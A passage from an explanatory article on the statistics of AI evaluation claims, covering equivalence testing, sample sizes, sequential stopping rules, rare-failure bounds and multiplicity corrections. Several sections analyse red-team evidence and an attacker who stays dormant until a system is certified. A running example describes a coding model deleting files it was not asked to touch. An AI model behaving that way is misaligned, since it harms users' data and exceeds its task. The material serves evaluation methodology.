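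Five of the claims came with too little usable information to check their sample size. Singh checked whether the other 11 were based on enough items for a tolerance of 2 points. No source had reported its own disagreement rate, so Singh used rates from the public comparisons. Only the claim from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ fell short, with 1,838 items when 2,010 were required. Singh treated even this shortfall as uncertain, because a lower but plausible disagreement rate would reduce the requirement to 1,364.

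With the corrected formula, those requirements become about 2,780 and 1,890, so the GPTQ paper has too few items at both rates. The other ten still have enough, even at the higher disagreement rates Singh considered. Most of these developers apparently had enough data for a tolerance of 2 points but never stated one. But the check is lenient because it pools all the items behind a claim, and a claim about one benchmark among several would rest on fewer.

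The number of undersized claims changed three times during the audit. The registration set a tolerance of 2 points and added a second test "at the claim's own margin when it states one". No source stated a margin, but Singh used the largest difference each source had reported, which raised the count from one to five. The count fell to four when Singh excluded a claim about a measure the formula doesn't cover. Ten days later, Singh withdrew the interpretation and the count returned to one. A reported difference is a result, so using it as a tolerance holds developers to a limit they never chose.

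### GPTQ against AWQ

The last part of the study compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the weights. Singh applied them to four models at 4 bits, drew five text samples, and gave both methods the same sample each time. Testing the four models on two benchmarks gave eight comparisons.

The registered hypothesis was that the choice of text sample can change which method wins. It would be supported if the winner changed in at least three of the eight comparisons, or if, in at least four, one method's scores varied across samples by at least as much as the average gap between the methods. It would be disconfirmed if the winner changed in at most one comparison and the variation was less than half the gap in at least six. Any other result would be inconclusive. The winner changed in five comparisons and the variation matched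 or exceeded the gap in seven, so the hypothesis was supported on both criteria.

In one comparison on the maths benchmark GSM8K, GPTQ averaged 74.3% and AWQ 73.7%, but they disagreed on 17.7% of items. Depending on the text sample, GPTQ ranged from 2.2 points ahead to 2.3 points behind. An equivalence claim with a tolerance of 2 points would need about 3,780 items by the corrected formula, but the test had 1,000.

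The GSM8K results are imprecise, as Singh acknowledges. The MMLU results, each based on 14,042 questions, are stronger, and all four met the second criterion, which alone would have been enough for the verdict. Neither criterion includes a tolerance, so two methods whose ranking kept switching by a hundredth of a point would also have satisfied the rule. The observed swings were larger. On MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ ranged from 4.7 points behind AWQ to 1.8 ahead.

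Singh ends with a reporting standard for any claim that two models are equivalent:

- declare the tolerance;
- run the paired equivalence test at that tolerance;
- report the share of items that changed alongside the net difference;
- compare the number of items tested with the number required;
- release the result for every item.

The last requirement is probably the most valuable. The files are only a few megabytes, and they let a reader apply a different tolerance or correct a mistaken formula. But an evaluation could meet all five requirements and still overstate its evidence, because the standard doesn't cover whether the items are independent.

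### Observations that are not independent

Suppose the firm has only 535 items, so it runs both versions four times on each and counts 2,140 pairs of runs. Repeated runs on the same item tend to succeed or fail together, as in Kwon's study of code review, so they add less information than new items would.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the repeats are. It is 0 if two runs of the same item are no more alike than runs of different items, and 1 if repeats always give the same result. The design effect is the factor by which this reduces the amount of data:

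design effect = 1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation

With four repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the firm's 2,140 pairs carry as much information as about 856 independent ones. A correct analysis would have only about 16% power. If an analyst treated the pairs as independent, the interval would be too narrow, and an update that caused a 2-point drop would pass as equivalent in about 15% of tests instead of 5%.

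Repeats still have some value, because they average out the randomness in a model's answers. In this example, the firm could reach 80% power with about 1,340 items run four times each, instead of 2,140 run once. That is worth doing if experts have to write each item by hand and the runs are cheap.

In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the researchers calculated that they needed 55 pairs of runs per model to detect an effect on the score. The main experiment used 36 tasks with 13 repeats each, or 468 pairs. Clustering produced a design effect of 2.4 to 12.4, so those pairs were equivalent to only about 38 to 195 independent ones. The researchers acknowledge that their power calculation no longer applied, so they instead report the smallest effect that 36 tasks could detect. For correctness, this was between 3 and 21 points, depending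 on the model.

The opposite choice, treating each complete run as one observation, can also mislead. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested whether two conditions were equivalent within 5 points, using three runs of each. The test passed, but the runs differed only because the model's servers don't return the same output each time. The narrow interval therefore shows that the score is repeatable and gives little evidence of how the conditions would compare on other problems. A paired test on the 5,000 problems would have been better, but the researchers hadn't kept the records that link each problem across conditions. The paper rightly calls the equivalence result "suggestive".

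Different items can overlap too. Five coding problems that differ only in their variable names provide little more information than one, and reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage. Miller therefore calculates a clustered standard error, which starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds the products of the deviations from the average for each pair of items in the same group. If items in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, these products are positive and the interval widens. The software library *evalci* (2026) gets a similar result by resampling whole groups, as Dhuri did with code repositories.

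GPTQ and AWQ use a sample of text when compressing a model. On MMLU, the choice of text sample moved accuracy by 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as the choice of questions did, and testing on more questions can't reduce that variation. A claim about the method therefore needs several copies compressed with different text samples, although one copy is enough for a claim about that copy alone.

### Adding data after an inconclusive result

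The firm's estimate of −1.0 from 1,000 items was inconclusive. If the firm tests another 1,000, recalculates the interval, and repeats this until the claim passes, each recalculation increases the chance of accepting a false claim.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often repeated testing produces a false positive when two treatments are equally good. If investigators test for a difference at the 5% level and stop at the first significant result, the chance is 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With unlimited looks, a false positive is eventually certain. Repeated checks also make false claims of equivalence more likely. If the update really lowers the score by 2 points and the firm checks after every 1,000 items up to 5,000, it will wrongly announce equivalence about 13% of the time.

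The practice was common in medicine. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 investigators had analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Pocock's solution was the group-sequential design, in which investigators fix the number of looks beforehand and apply a stricter test at each. With five looks, each test uses a significance level of 1.58%, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. He illustrated this with data from a lymphoma trial. At the last of five looks, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis but was above the 0.0158 threshold. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

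The firm could register two looks at the data, at 1,500 and 3,000 items. To keep the overall risk of a false equivalence verdict at 5%, it would use an interval of 1.875 standard errors to each side instead of 1.645. If the update changed nothing, the claim would pass at the first look about 43% of the time and by the second about 90% of the time. The firm would use about 2,350 items on average, compared with about 2,710 for a single test with the same power, but it would need all 3,000 if the claim did not pass at the first look.

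Other designs divide the permitted error differently. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, the O'Brien–Fleming method sets very strict thresholds at early looks and a threshold of about 4% at the last of five, so the final analysis is almost as powerful as an ordinary one. Alpha-spending methods fix how quickly the permitted error is used up as data accumulate. They don't require evenly spaced looks, so they suit an evaluator who can't predict how many runs will finish each week.

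Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, allows a look after every observation. Suppose the firm claims only that the new version is "no more than 2 points worse". If accuracy is unchanged, half of the items that change outcome will be losses. If accuracy fell by 2 points and 10% of items changed, 6% were losses and 4% gains, so losses make up 60% of the changes. The firm starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it as follows:

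- for each gain, multiply by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25;
- for each loss, multiply by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83;
- stop and announce support if the ratio reaches 19;
- stop without support if it falls to 1/19.

With these limits, the test has about a 5% chance of supporting the claim when accuracy has truly dropped by 2 points, and about a 5% chance of stopping without support when accuracy is unchanged. If accuracy is unchanged, the test needs about 1,300 items on average, roughly half as many as a test with a fixed number of items and the same error rates. Reaching the lower limit doesn't defeat the claim, because a 1-point drop could also produce that result.

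With a true drop of 1 point, gains and losses nearly balance, and the ratio can stay between the stopping thresholds for a long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this risk of never stopping may explain why few clinical trials use Wald's test. In this example the test would eventually stop, but nobody could predict when, so the firm should register a maximum number of items and call the claim inconclusive if the test hasn't stopped by then.

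An evaluator can also extend a test because the disagreement rate was higher than expected. The firm could register a check after 500 items that counts how many changed outcome, without revealing how many were gains or losses. If 20% changed instead of 10%, the firm would double the planned sample. It would learn little from the count about which version is ahead, so this check affects the error rate much less than looking at the estimate does. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* applies this idea to medical tests given to the same patients, where the required sample also depends on how often the tests disagree.

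If the firm registered no extension, its safest course is to leave the first result as inconclusive and register a new test on fresh items. It can use the first test to choose the sample size but should base the new verdict only on the new data. The new test has its own 5% error rate, so a firm that kept running new tests until one passed could mislead its customers. If the update really lowered the score by 2 points, five large, separate tests would produce at least one false verdict of equivalence about 23% of the time. The firm therefore has to publish the failures along with the success.

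## Rare failures and tail counts

The firm also wants to claim that its coding model "deletes files it was not asked to touch in fewer than 1% of tasks". The normal approximation behind the earlier sample-size formulas fails here, because a test for a rare failure may produce only two or three cases, or none.

### Why the number of failures matters more than the number of tasks

Suppose one test finds 4 failures in 1,000 tasks and another finds 4 in 10,000. The 95% intervals run from about 0.11% to 1.02% in the first test and from 0.011% to 0.102% in the second. The larger test's interval has a much lower upper end, but in both cases the upper end is about nine times the lower end. That ratio depends almost entirely on the tail count, the number of rare cases observed. With 100 failures, the upper end would be only about 1.5 times the lower, however many tasks the test included.

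Comparisons have the same problem. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested how language models adapt to a user's state. Raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases when the model was steered by what the study calls the correct policy, and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to +15.7, and the study rightly does not claim that steering reduces safety. With only seven failures in 144 cases, the difference would have been significant only if all seven had occurred in the same group.

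Running each task once can also miss failures that occur only sometimes. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), AI agents attempted each business task, such as closing a support case, eight times. Thirteen combinations of model and task failed at least once, with 21 failures across their 104 runs, so a single run of one of these combinations would have missed the problem about 80% of the time on average. The combinations that never failed aren't necessarily safe, because eight runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

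### When there are no failures

The usual formula for a standard error gives zero if a test finds no failures, so the interval runs from zero to zero, as it did for bugs in Dhuri's study of coding agents. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from emergency medicine to use exact binomial intervals instead. For a clean result the exact bound is easy to derive:

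1. If the true failure rate is p, one task passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. A rate is excluded at 95% confidence if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore the rate at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
3. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore close to 3/n.

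This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no complications, and recommended it for samples above 30. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with the exact bound of 9.5%. The 3 is for a one-sided 95% bound; a two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% in each tail, which raises the upper end to about 3.7/n.

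To support a claim of "fewer than 1%", the firm needs 299 tasks without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. It can also allow for some failures by testing more:

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of support if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The smallest test takes little work to run, but even a model that fails only one task in a thousand would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

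The firm has to choose a row in advance, because continuing to 473 tasks after one failure in the first 299 would raise the risk of supporting a false claim from 5% to about 7.6%.

A count of zero failures also can't be interpreted without the number of tasks. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that passed because it counted zero violations among checks that had never run. The fix was to add a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and to report the number of checks with the result.

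The upper bound on the failure rate is easy to misuse as an estimate. A model with no failures in 500 tasks has a bound of 0.6%, and one with no failures in 5,000 has a bound of 0.06%. The second bound is lower because that model was tested on more tasks, which doesn't show that the model is ten times safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when they are used in later calculations. If the firm replaced the first model with the second because of these figures, it would be assuming a safety gain that it had not measured.

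### A complete rule for 500 tasks

Suppose the firm registers 500 independently drawn tasks, one run of each, and a 5% error rate on each side. The rule starts from a model that sits exactly at the tolerance, with a true failure rate of 1%. The probability of exactly k failures is then

P(k) = C(500, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks fail. Adding up these probabilities gives the figures that matter for the rule:

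| Failures | Probability of this many or fewer | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 96.0% |
| 9 | 96.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 3.1% |

A model at the tolerance produces one failure or none in 4.0% of tests, which is within the 5% limit, but two or fewer in 12.3%, which is not. At the other end, it produces ten or more in 3.1% of tests and nine or more in 6.7%. The rule is therefore:

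- supported, with 0 or 1 failures;
- inconclusive, with 2 to 9 failures;
- defeated, with 10 or more failures.

The inconclusive range looks wide. Two failures are 0.4% of the tasks, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.25%. Nine failures are 1.8%, nearly double the tolerance, but are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.94%. The next table shows how often each verdict would occur.

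| True failure rate | Supported | Inconclusive | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| 2% | 0% | 46% | 54% |
| 3% | 0% | 7% | 93% |

If the firm expects a failure rate of about 0.5%, this test will probably be inconclusive even if the claim is true. A test with about 1,940 tasks that allows up to 12 failures would have at least an 80% chance of supporting the claim at that rate.

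*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applied a similar rule to 190 evaluations of automated decision models. The models were supposed to break a stated guarantee in at most 5% of random draws. The paper classified each guarantee as kept, broken or undetermined, and repeated the undetermined cases with 10,000 draws instead of 2,000. By the same binomial calculation, the extra draws narrow the undetermined range from roughly 4–6% to roughly 4.6–5.4%. Because borderline cases are tested twice, the error rate is slightly higher than for a single test.

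### How much a clean red-team result should change a belief

In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two specific failure rates, an elevated one and an acceptable one half as large. The measure is a likelihood ratio, as in the earlier calculation for non-significant results:

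ratio for a clean result = ((1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))ⁿ

The widely used benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a failure, the likelihood ratio for an elevated failure rate of 0.1% against a rate of 0.05% is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one from 50% to 44%. A single failure is twice as probable at the elevated rate, and combined with the 519 passes it gives a ratio of 1.54, which would raise the probability from 50% to 61%.

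| Elevated rate | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur also correctly calculates the rate at which a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence. When comparing failure rates of p and p/2 over n prompts, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is about −np/2 for a clean result and 0.69 − np/2 for one failure, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. These values are equally far from zero when np is about 0.69, which with 520 prompts gives a rate of 0.13%. For rarer harms, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

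For more common harms, a result with no failures is stronger evidence. Kaur emphasises that at a rate of 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But at 1% both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the elevated rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts and the acceptable rate predicts between two and three. Kaur notes that one failure becomes evidence for safety once the rate exceeds about 0.27%. The two results therefore point in opposite directions, with the clean result stronger, only when the rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Quoting the 1% comparison to show that clean results outweigh observed harm would be a misuse of it.

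When failures are rare enough, no affordable benchmark provides much evidence about their rate. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds that the rate is elevated, the elevated rate has to be above about 14 in a million. To cut the odds to a tenth of their original value, it has to be above about 46 in a million. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is too rare to test this way, since nobody has measured the rates for harms such as help with biological weapons.

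Finding no failures in 520 prompts excludes every failure rate above 0.57% at 95% confidence, which is enough to support "fewer than 1%". It does little to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%, because 520 prompts would usually produce no failures at either rate. To support "fewer than 0.1%", the evaluator would need 2,995 prompts with no failures. Seven of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined have the 299 prompts needed to support "fewer than 1%", but none comes close to 2,995.

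Both kinds of calculation assume independent trials, so near-duplicate prompts make a clean result look stronger than it is. They also assume a fixed scoring rule. If two graders differed as much as the two in PRISM, the same model would meet many tolerances under one grader but not the other.

The unit of counting also matters, as Kaur's reading of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows. The card reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval is 0.33% to 3.09%, so a claim of "fewer than 1%" would be inconclusive. The developers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so the rate per response, which is what a user would experience, can't be calculated.

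Skilled red teamers can get much more evidence from fewer trials. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5, so a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee an informative test. A campaign of a hundred messages from one expert counts as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last.

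### Measuring how extreme the worst cases are

Some evaluations score severity instead of counting failures. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether models with the same average toxicity could differ in their tail index, which measures how quickly extreme scores thin out. The index is zero if they thin out exponentially, positive if they do so more slowly, and negative if scores have a hard upper limit. To estimate it, the analyst fits a standard curve to only the scores above a high threshold. With 30,000 prompts, a threshold at the 95th percentile leaves 1,500 scores, and one at the 99th leaves 300.

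Zhou worked out how many extreme cases per model a conventional test needs to detect a difference of 0.10 with 80% power:

cases = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + index)² / difference²

For an index near zero this comes to about 1,570 cases, or 31,400 prompts at the 95th percentile. The study's limit of 30,000 prompts falls slightly short. A pair of models also had to pass five registered gates:

- their average scores are equivalent within a stated tolerance;
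- the averages of their worst tenths are equivalent within a wider one;
- each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold;
- the curve fits those scores;
- the index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points either way.

The claim passes if at least one pair clears every gate, has 95% intervals for the index that don't overlap, and has estimates that differ by more than 0.10. Otherwise, the registered verdict is "KILL".

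A pilot shows why the third gate is there. Zhou added random noise to the inputs of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and ran 2,000 prompts with and without it. The index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, an apparent effect of 0.28, and the curve fitted well in both conditions. But each estimate was based on 100 extreme cases. The standard error of the difference, by Zhou's formula, was about 0.26, so the effect was only about one standard error. The effect shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

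Other gates caught further mistakes. The toxicity classifier can't give a score above 1, and many of the worst responses scored just below that limit, which made the curve-fitting return indices of about 0.9 to 1.2 at the 95th percentile. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a ceiling, the indices at the 99th percentile were close to zero or slightly negative. One pair of models then differed by 0.139 at the 97th percentile, which was enough to pass, but the result didn't hold at neighbouring thresholds.

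In the final analysis, none of the six pairs among four models passed, and Zhou returned the verdict "KILL". By the definitions used here, this result is inconclusive, although Zhou calls it stronger than an ordinary non-significant result because the sample-size gate ensures enough data. Five pairs failed the equivalence gates, so the claim was never tested on them. The sixth pair differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 limit, and combining the two models' intervals gives a range of about −0.06 to +0.25. To defeat the claim for that pair, the whole range would have to lie between −0.10 and +0.10.

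The sample-size gate doesn't justify the stronger reading. In Zhou's simulations, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time, even with plenty of extreme cases. After seeing the data, Zhou moved the threshold to the 99th percentile, which left the final analysis with 300 extreme cases per model, below the gate's minimum of 500. The stability gate can't be fully applied at that threshold either, since there is no 101st percentile. Strictly, no pair was eligible, so the rule would have returned "KILL" without testing anything.

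In the discussion, Zhou says the "KILL" verdict is best read as no effect of the required size detected in the one suitable pair, not as proof that no effect exists. "KILL" may be a reasonable decision about whether to keep working on an idea, but a rule about whether the idea is true needs a separate verdict for cases where too little evidence passed the gates.

### What a clean result leaves out

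A confidence bound applies to the population the tasks came from. Suppose the firm draws 500 Python tasks and finds no deleted files. If the model deletes files only when it works on old Windows scripts, a Python test of any size could find no deletions while customers with such scripts lose data every day. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with each other and under 0.06 with the real messages. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble the real attacks they were written to imitate. As Kaur acknowledges, no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this against.

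The number of attempts also matters. The firm's customers send a million requests a month, so a clean test of 500 tasks is compatible with almost 6,000 deletions a month. For a task with several steps, the calculation also depends on what happens after a failed step. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published test in which Gemini models had to complete four milestones in order. Evaluators started a model ten times from each milestone, and all forty runs failed. The reanalysis calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

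If the success rate at every milestone were 8.8%, forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so the data can't exclude success rates up to about 8.8%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the forty failures cover at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computation. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the forty failures cover just 10 attempts. Both calculations assume that an agent starting from a prepared milestone does at least as well as one that got there by itself, which the test doesn't check.

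Attackers who adapt are a harder problem, because they can change the failure rate after the test. Inderjeet Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who does nothing until the system has been certified. Until then the data are the same as they would be with no attacker, so a larger sample or a stricter threshold can't reveal the attacker. In trials with a simulated banking assistant, attacks that began after certification caused about two extra security violations for every four tasks (interval 1.67 to 2.29). Monitoring the system after certification, with the power to withdraw its certificate, cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though part of that reduction came from stopping the assistant before it had finished the tasks.

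## Several claims in one evaluation: multiplicity and fallback claims

Besides its claims about accuracy and deleted files, the firm could test claims about speed and refusals on the same update, and a separate accuracy claim for each programming language. Each extra test is another chance for a false claim to pass. If the firm tests 20 false claims independently at a 5% error rate, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of announcing at least one of them.

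Statisticians call this problem multiplicity. It also arises with a single claim if the data are tested repeatedly as they accumulate. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives a milder example. If a useless drug undergoes ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, it will appear to work on at least one about 22% of the time. Related tests tend to give false positives together, which usually lowers the figure but doesn't remove the problem.

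### Bonferroni and Holm

Suppose the firm claims that the update improved accuracy in four languages, and the tests give these p-values:

- Python: 0.030
- SQL: 0.20
- Java: 0.004
- shell scripts: 0.015

Without a correction, every claim except the one about SQL passes at 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Only Java passes. The method works because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the four separate chances, which is 4 × 1.25% = 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

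Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each success:

1. Compare the smallest p-value, 0.004 for Java, with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. It passes.
2. Compare the next, 0.015 for shell scripts, with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. It passes.
3. Compare the next, 0.030 for Python, with 0.05/2 = 0.025. It fails, so the procedure stops and SQL fails too.

Holm's method can safely relax the threshold because it tests the claims in order, starting with the smallest p-value. Suppose three of the four claims are false. When the method reaches the first false claim, it can have passed at most the one true claim, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three false claims has a p-value that low is at most 5%. The same argument works for any number of false claims.

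Holm's method supports every claim that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so it is usually the better choice. Bonferroni's main advantage is that it also gives a simple set of intervals, one for each claim.

The correction has to cover every claim the firm would announce as a finding. The FDA doesn't ask for a correction for exploratory measures, because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions.

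### "At least one" and "all"

Whether a claim needs a multiplicity correction depends on its logical form. The claim "The update improved accuracy on at least one of ten benchmarks" can pass in ten ways, so the firm has to correct for ten tests.

The claim "The update changed accuracy by less than 2 points on all ten benchmarks" needs no correction for multiple tests. If it is false, accuracy changed by 2 points or more on at least one benchmark, and the claim can pass only if the equivalence test for that benchmark wrongly passes. This happens at most 5% of the time, however many other tests the firm runs. For the same reason, the two one-sided tests within each equivalence test need no correction, since both must pass.

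The FDA makes this distinction for drugs. A burn treatment could count as effective if it either speeds up wound closure or reduces scarring, so a trial that tests both needs a correction for multiplicity. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, and then the trial needs no correction.

A claim that requires every test to pass has less power than the individual tests. If two independent tests each have 80% power, both succeed only 64% of the time, and the FDA suggests raising each to about 90%. With ten independent benchmarks at 80% power each, all ten pass only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), even if the update changed nothing. For an 80% chance of supporting the whole claim, each test needs about 97.8% power. At 10% disagreement, that takes about 3,870 items per benchmark, compared with 2,140 for 80% power.

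Some statisticians have proposed compensating for the lost power by testing each measure at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA rejects this, because each measure is critical to the claim and needs sound evidence of its own.

A change of more than 2 points on any one benchmark defeats the claim "equivalent on all ten", so there are ten chances of a false defeat. If every true change were just inside the tolerance, ten independent tests at 5% would produce at least one false defeat about 40% of the time. The firm can use 90% intervals to support the claim, but it should use a 99% interval for each benchmark to defeat it.

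### Robustness across languages, attacks and subgroups

Most robustness claims are all-must-pass claims, whether they cover languages, types of attack or groups of users. Suppose the firm claims that its model deletes unrelated files in fewer than 1% of tasks in each of ten programming languages. It tests the model on 299 tasks per language and allows no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing in any one language, but only a 5% chance of passing in all ten. If the firm instead allows up to two failures in 628 tasks per language, the same model has about a 77% chance of passing in all ten.

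Pooling the languages would require fewer tasks, but it would test a claim about the overall failure rate instead of the rate in each language. With 2,990 tasks in total, the firm could allow up to 20 failures and still support an overall rate below 1%. A model that failed in 5% of shell-script tasks and never in the other nine languages would pass this test more than 90% of the time.

Now suppose the firm tests whether accuracy is equivalent in all ten languages, and nine pass while SQL is inconclusive. If the firm then announces equivalence in the other nine, its real rule is to announce whichever languages pass, because it would have left out any language that didn't. Under that rule, if the update lowered accuracy by exactly 2 points in five languages, the firm would wrongly announce equivalence in at least one of them about 23% of the time. An earlier draft of the FDA's guidance, quoted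 by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, warned that such analyses of failed trials "do not yield definitive results".

The firm can claim fewer than ten languages if it registered how it would choose them:

- It can name the smaller group in advance. Equivalence in all ten languages implies equivalence in the named nine, so testing both claims at 5% adds no error.
- It can leave the group open but require at least nine passes, with each test at 2.5% instead of 5%. If accuracy really changed too much in two or more languages, nine passes are possible only if at least one of any two such languages wrongly passes. The chance of that is at most 2 × 2.5% = 5%.

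The open version is useful because firms rarely know in advance which language will fail. With 3,870 items per language and no true change, at least nine languages would pass about 92% of the time, and all ten would pass about 61% of the time.

### A correction missing from the code

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated a study by Zhao on how to tell when a language model's reasoning has gone wrong. After each reasoning step, the model finishes the problem five times, and the method measures how much the answers vary, called entropy. Zhao had found that the final answer was more often right if entropy fell at every step, but that the size of the total fall did not predict correctness.

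Cochran tested four models on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and registered five hypotheses with Holm's correction. The analysis code left the correction out. Cochran disclosed this and applied the correction afterwards to the four p-values it covered, all from the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Claim | Benchmark | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rises in entropy mean fewer right answers | MATH-500 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0125 |
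| More rises in entropy mean fewer right answers | GSM8K | 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0167 |
| A fall at every step means more right answers | GSM8K | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 |
| A fall at every step means more right answers | MATH-500 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 |

All four pass easily, so the omission changed no verdict. But the registration did not specify how many tests the correction covered. It was unclear whether the claim about rises counted once or once per benchmark, and a registered claim about a filter for wrong answers had an interval but no p-value to rank. An earlier version of the paper applied Holm's method to 16 tests across all the models, which was not the registered set. The p-values here were small enough that the number of tests made no difference, but a smallest p-value of 0.01 would pass among four tests and fail among 16, so a registration should list every test by name.

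The claim about a fall at every step had to hold on both benchmarks, so it was an all-must-pass claim. Cochran counted it twice, which was stricter than necessary. Entering it once, with the larger of its two p-values, would have been enough.

The registration left one hypothesis out of the correction because it was a claim of no effect. Under this hypothesis, the size of the total fall is at most negligibly related to correctness, with a correlation between −0.10 and +0.10. Such a claim can also pass wrongly, and an equivalence test would give it a p-value, so there was no good reason to leave it out. For Qwen, the correlation was −0.018 on GSM8K (interval −0.074 to +0.038), which supports the claim, but +0.414 on MATH-500 (+0.342 to +0.489), which defeats it. Across the three standard models, the claim met its criterion in two of six cases.

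Cochran concludes that the claim holds in the one setting where Zhao had measured it but does not generalise. This narrower claim was not one of the five registered hypotheses, but it is more credible than a claim about whichever case came out best, because the setting came from Zhao's earlier study.

Another repair did change a verdict. The claim was that the filter would let through fewer wrong answers than the simple check for falling entropy when both accepted the same share of answers. Many answers had tied scores, so the code accepted too many, and every interval for the improvement included zero. Cochran then chose a rule for breaking ties, and the claim passed on both benchmarks, with improvements of 1.4 points (0.3 to 2.8) and 15.5 points (2.7 to 31.3). The repair brought the analysis closer to the registered plan, and the tie rule does not depend on whether an answer is right. But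 Cochran chose the rule after seeing the first result, so this verdict deserves less confidence than the other four.

### Procedures for fallback claims

A fallback claim is a weaker or narrower claim, registered with its own rule, that the firm may make if the test doesn't support its main claim. Several procedures let a firm register more than one claim while keeping the overall error rate at 5%.

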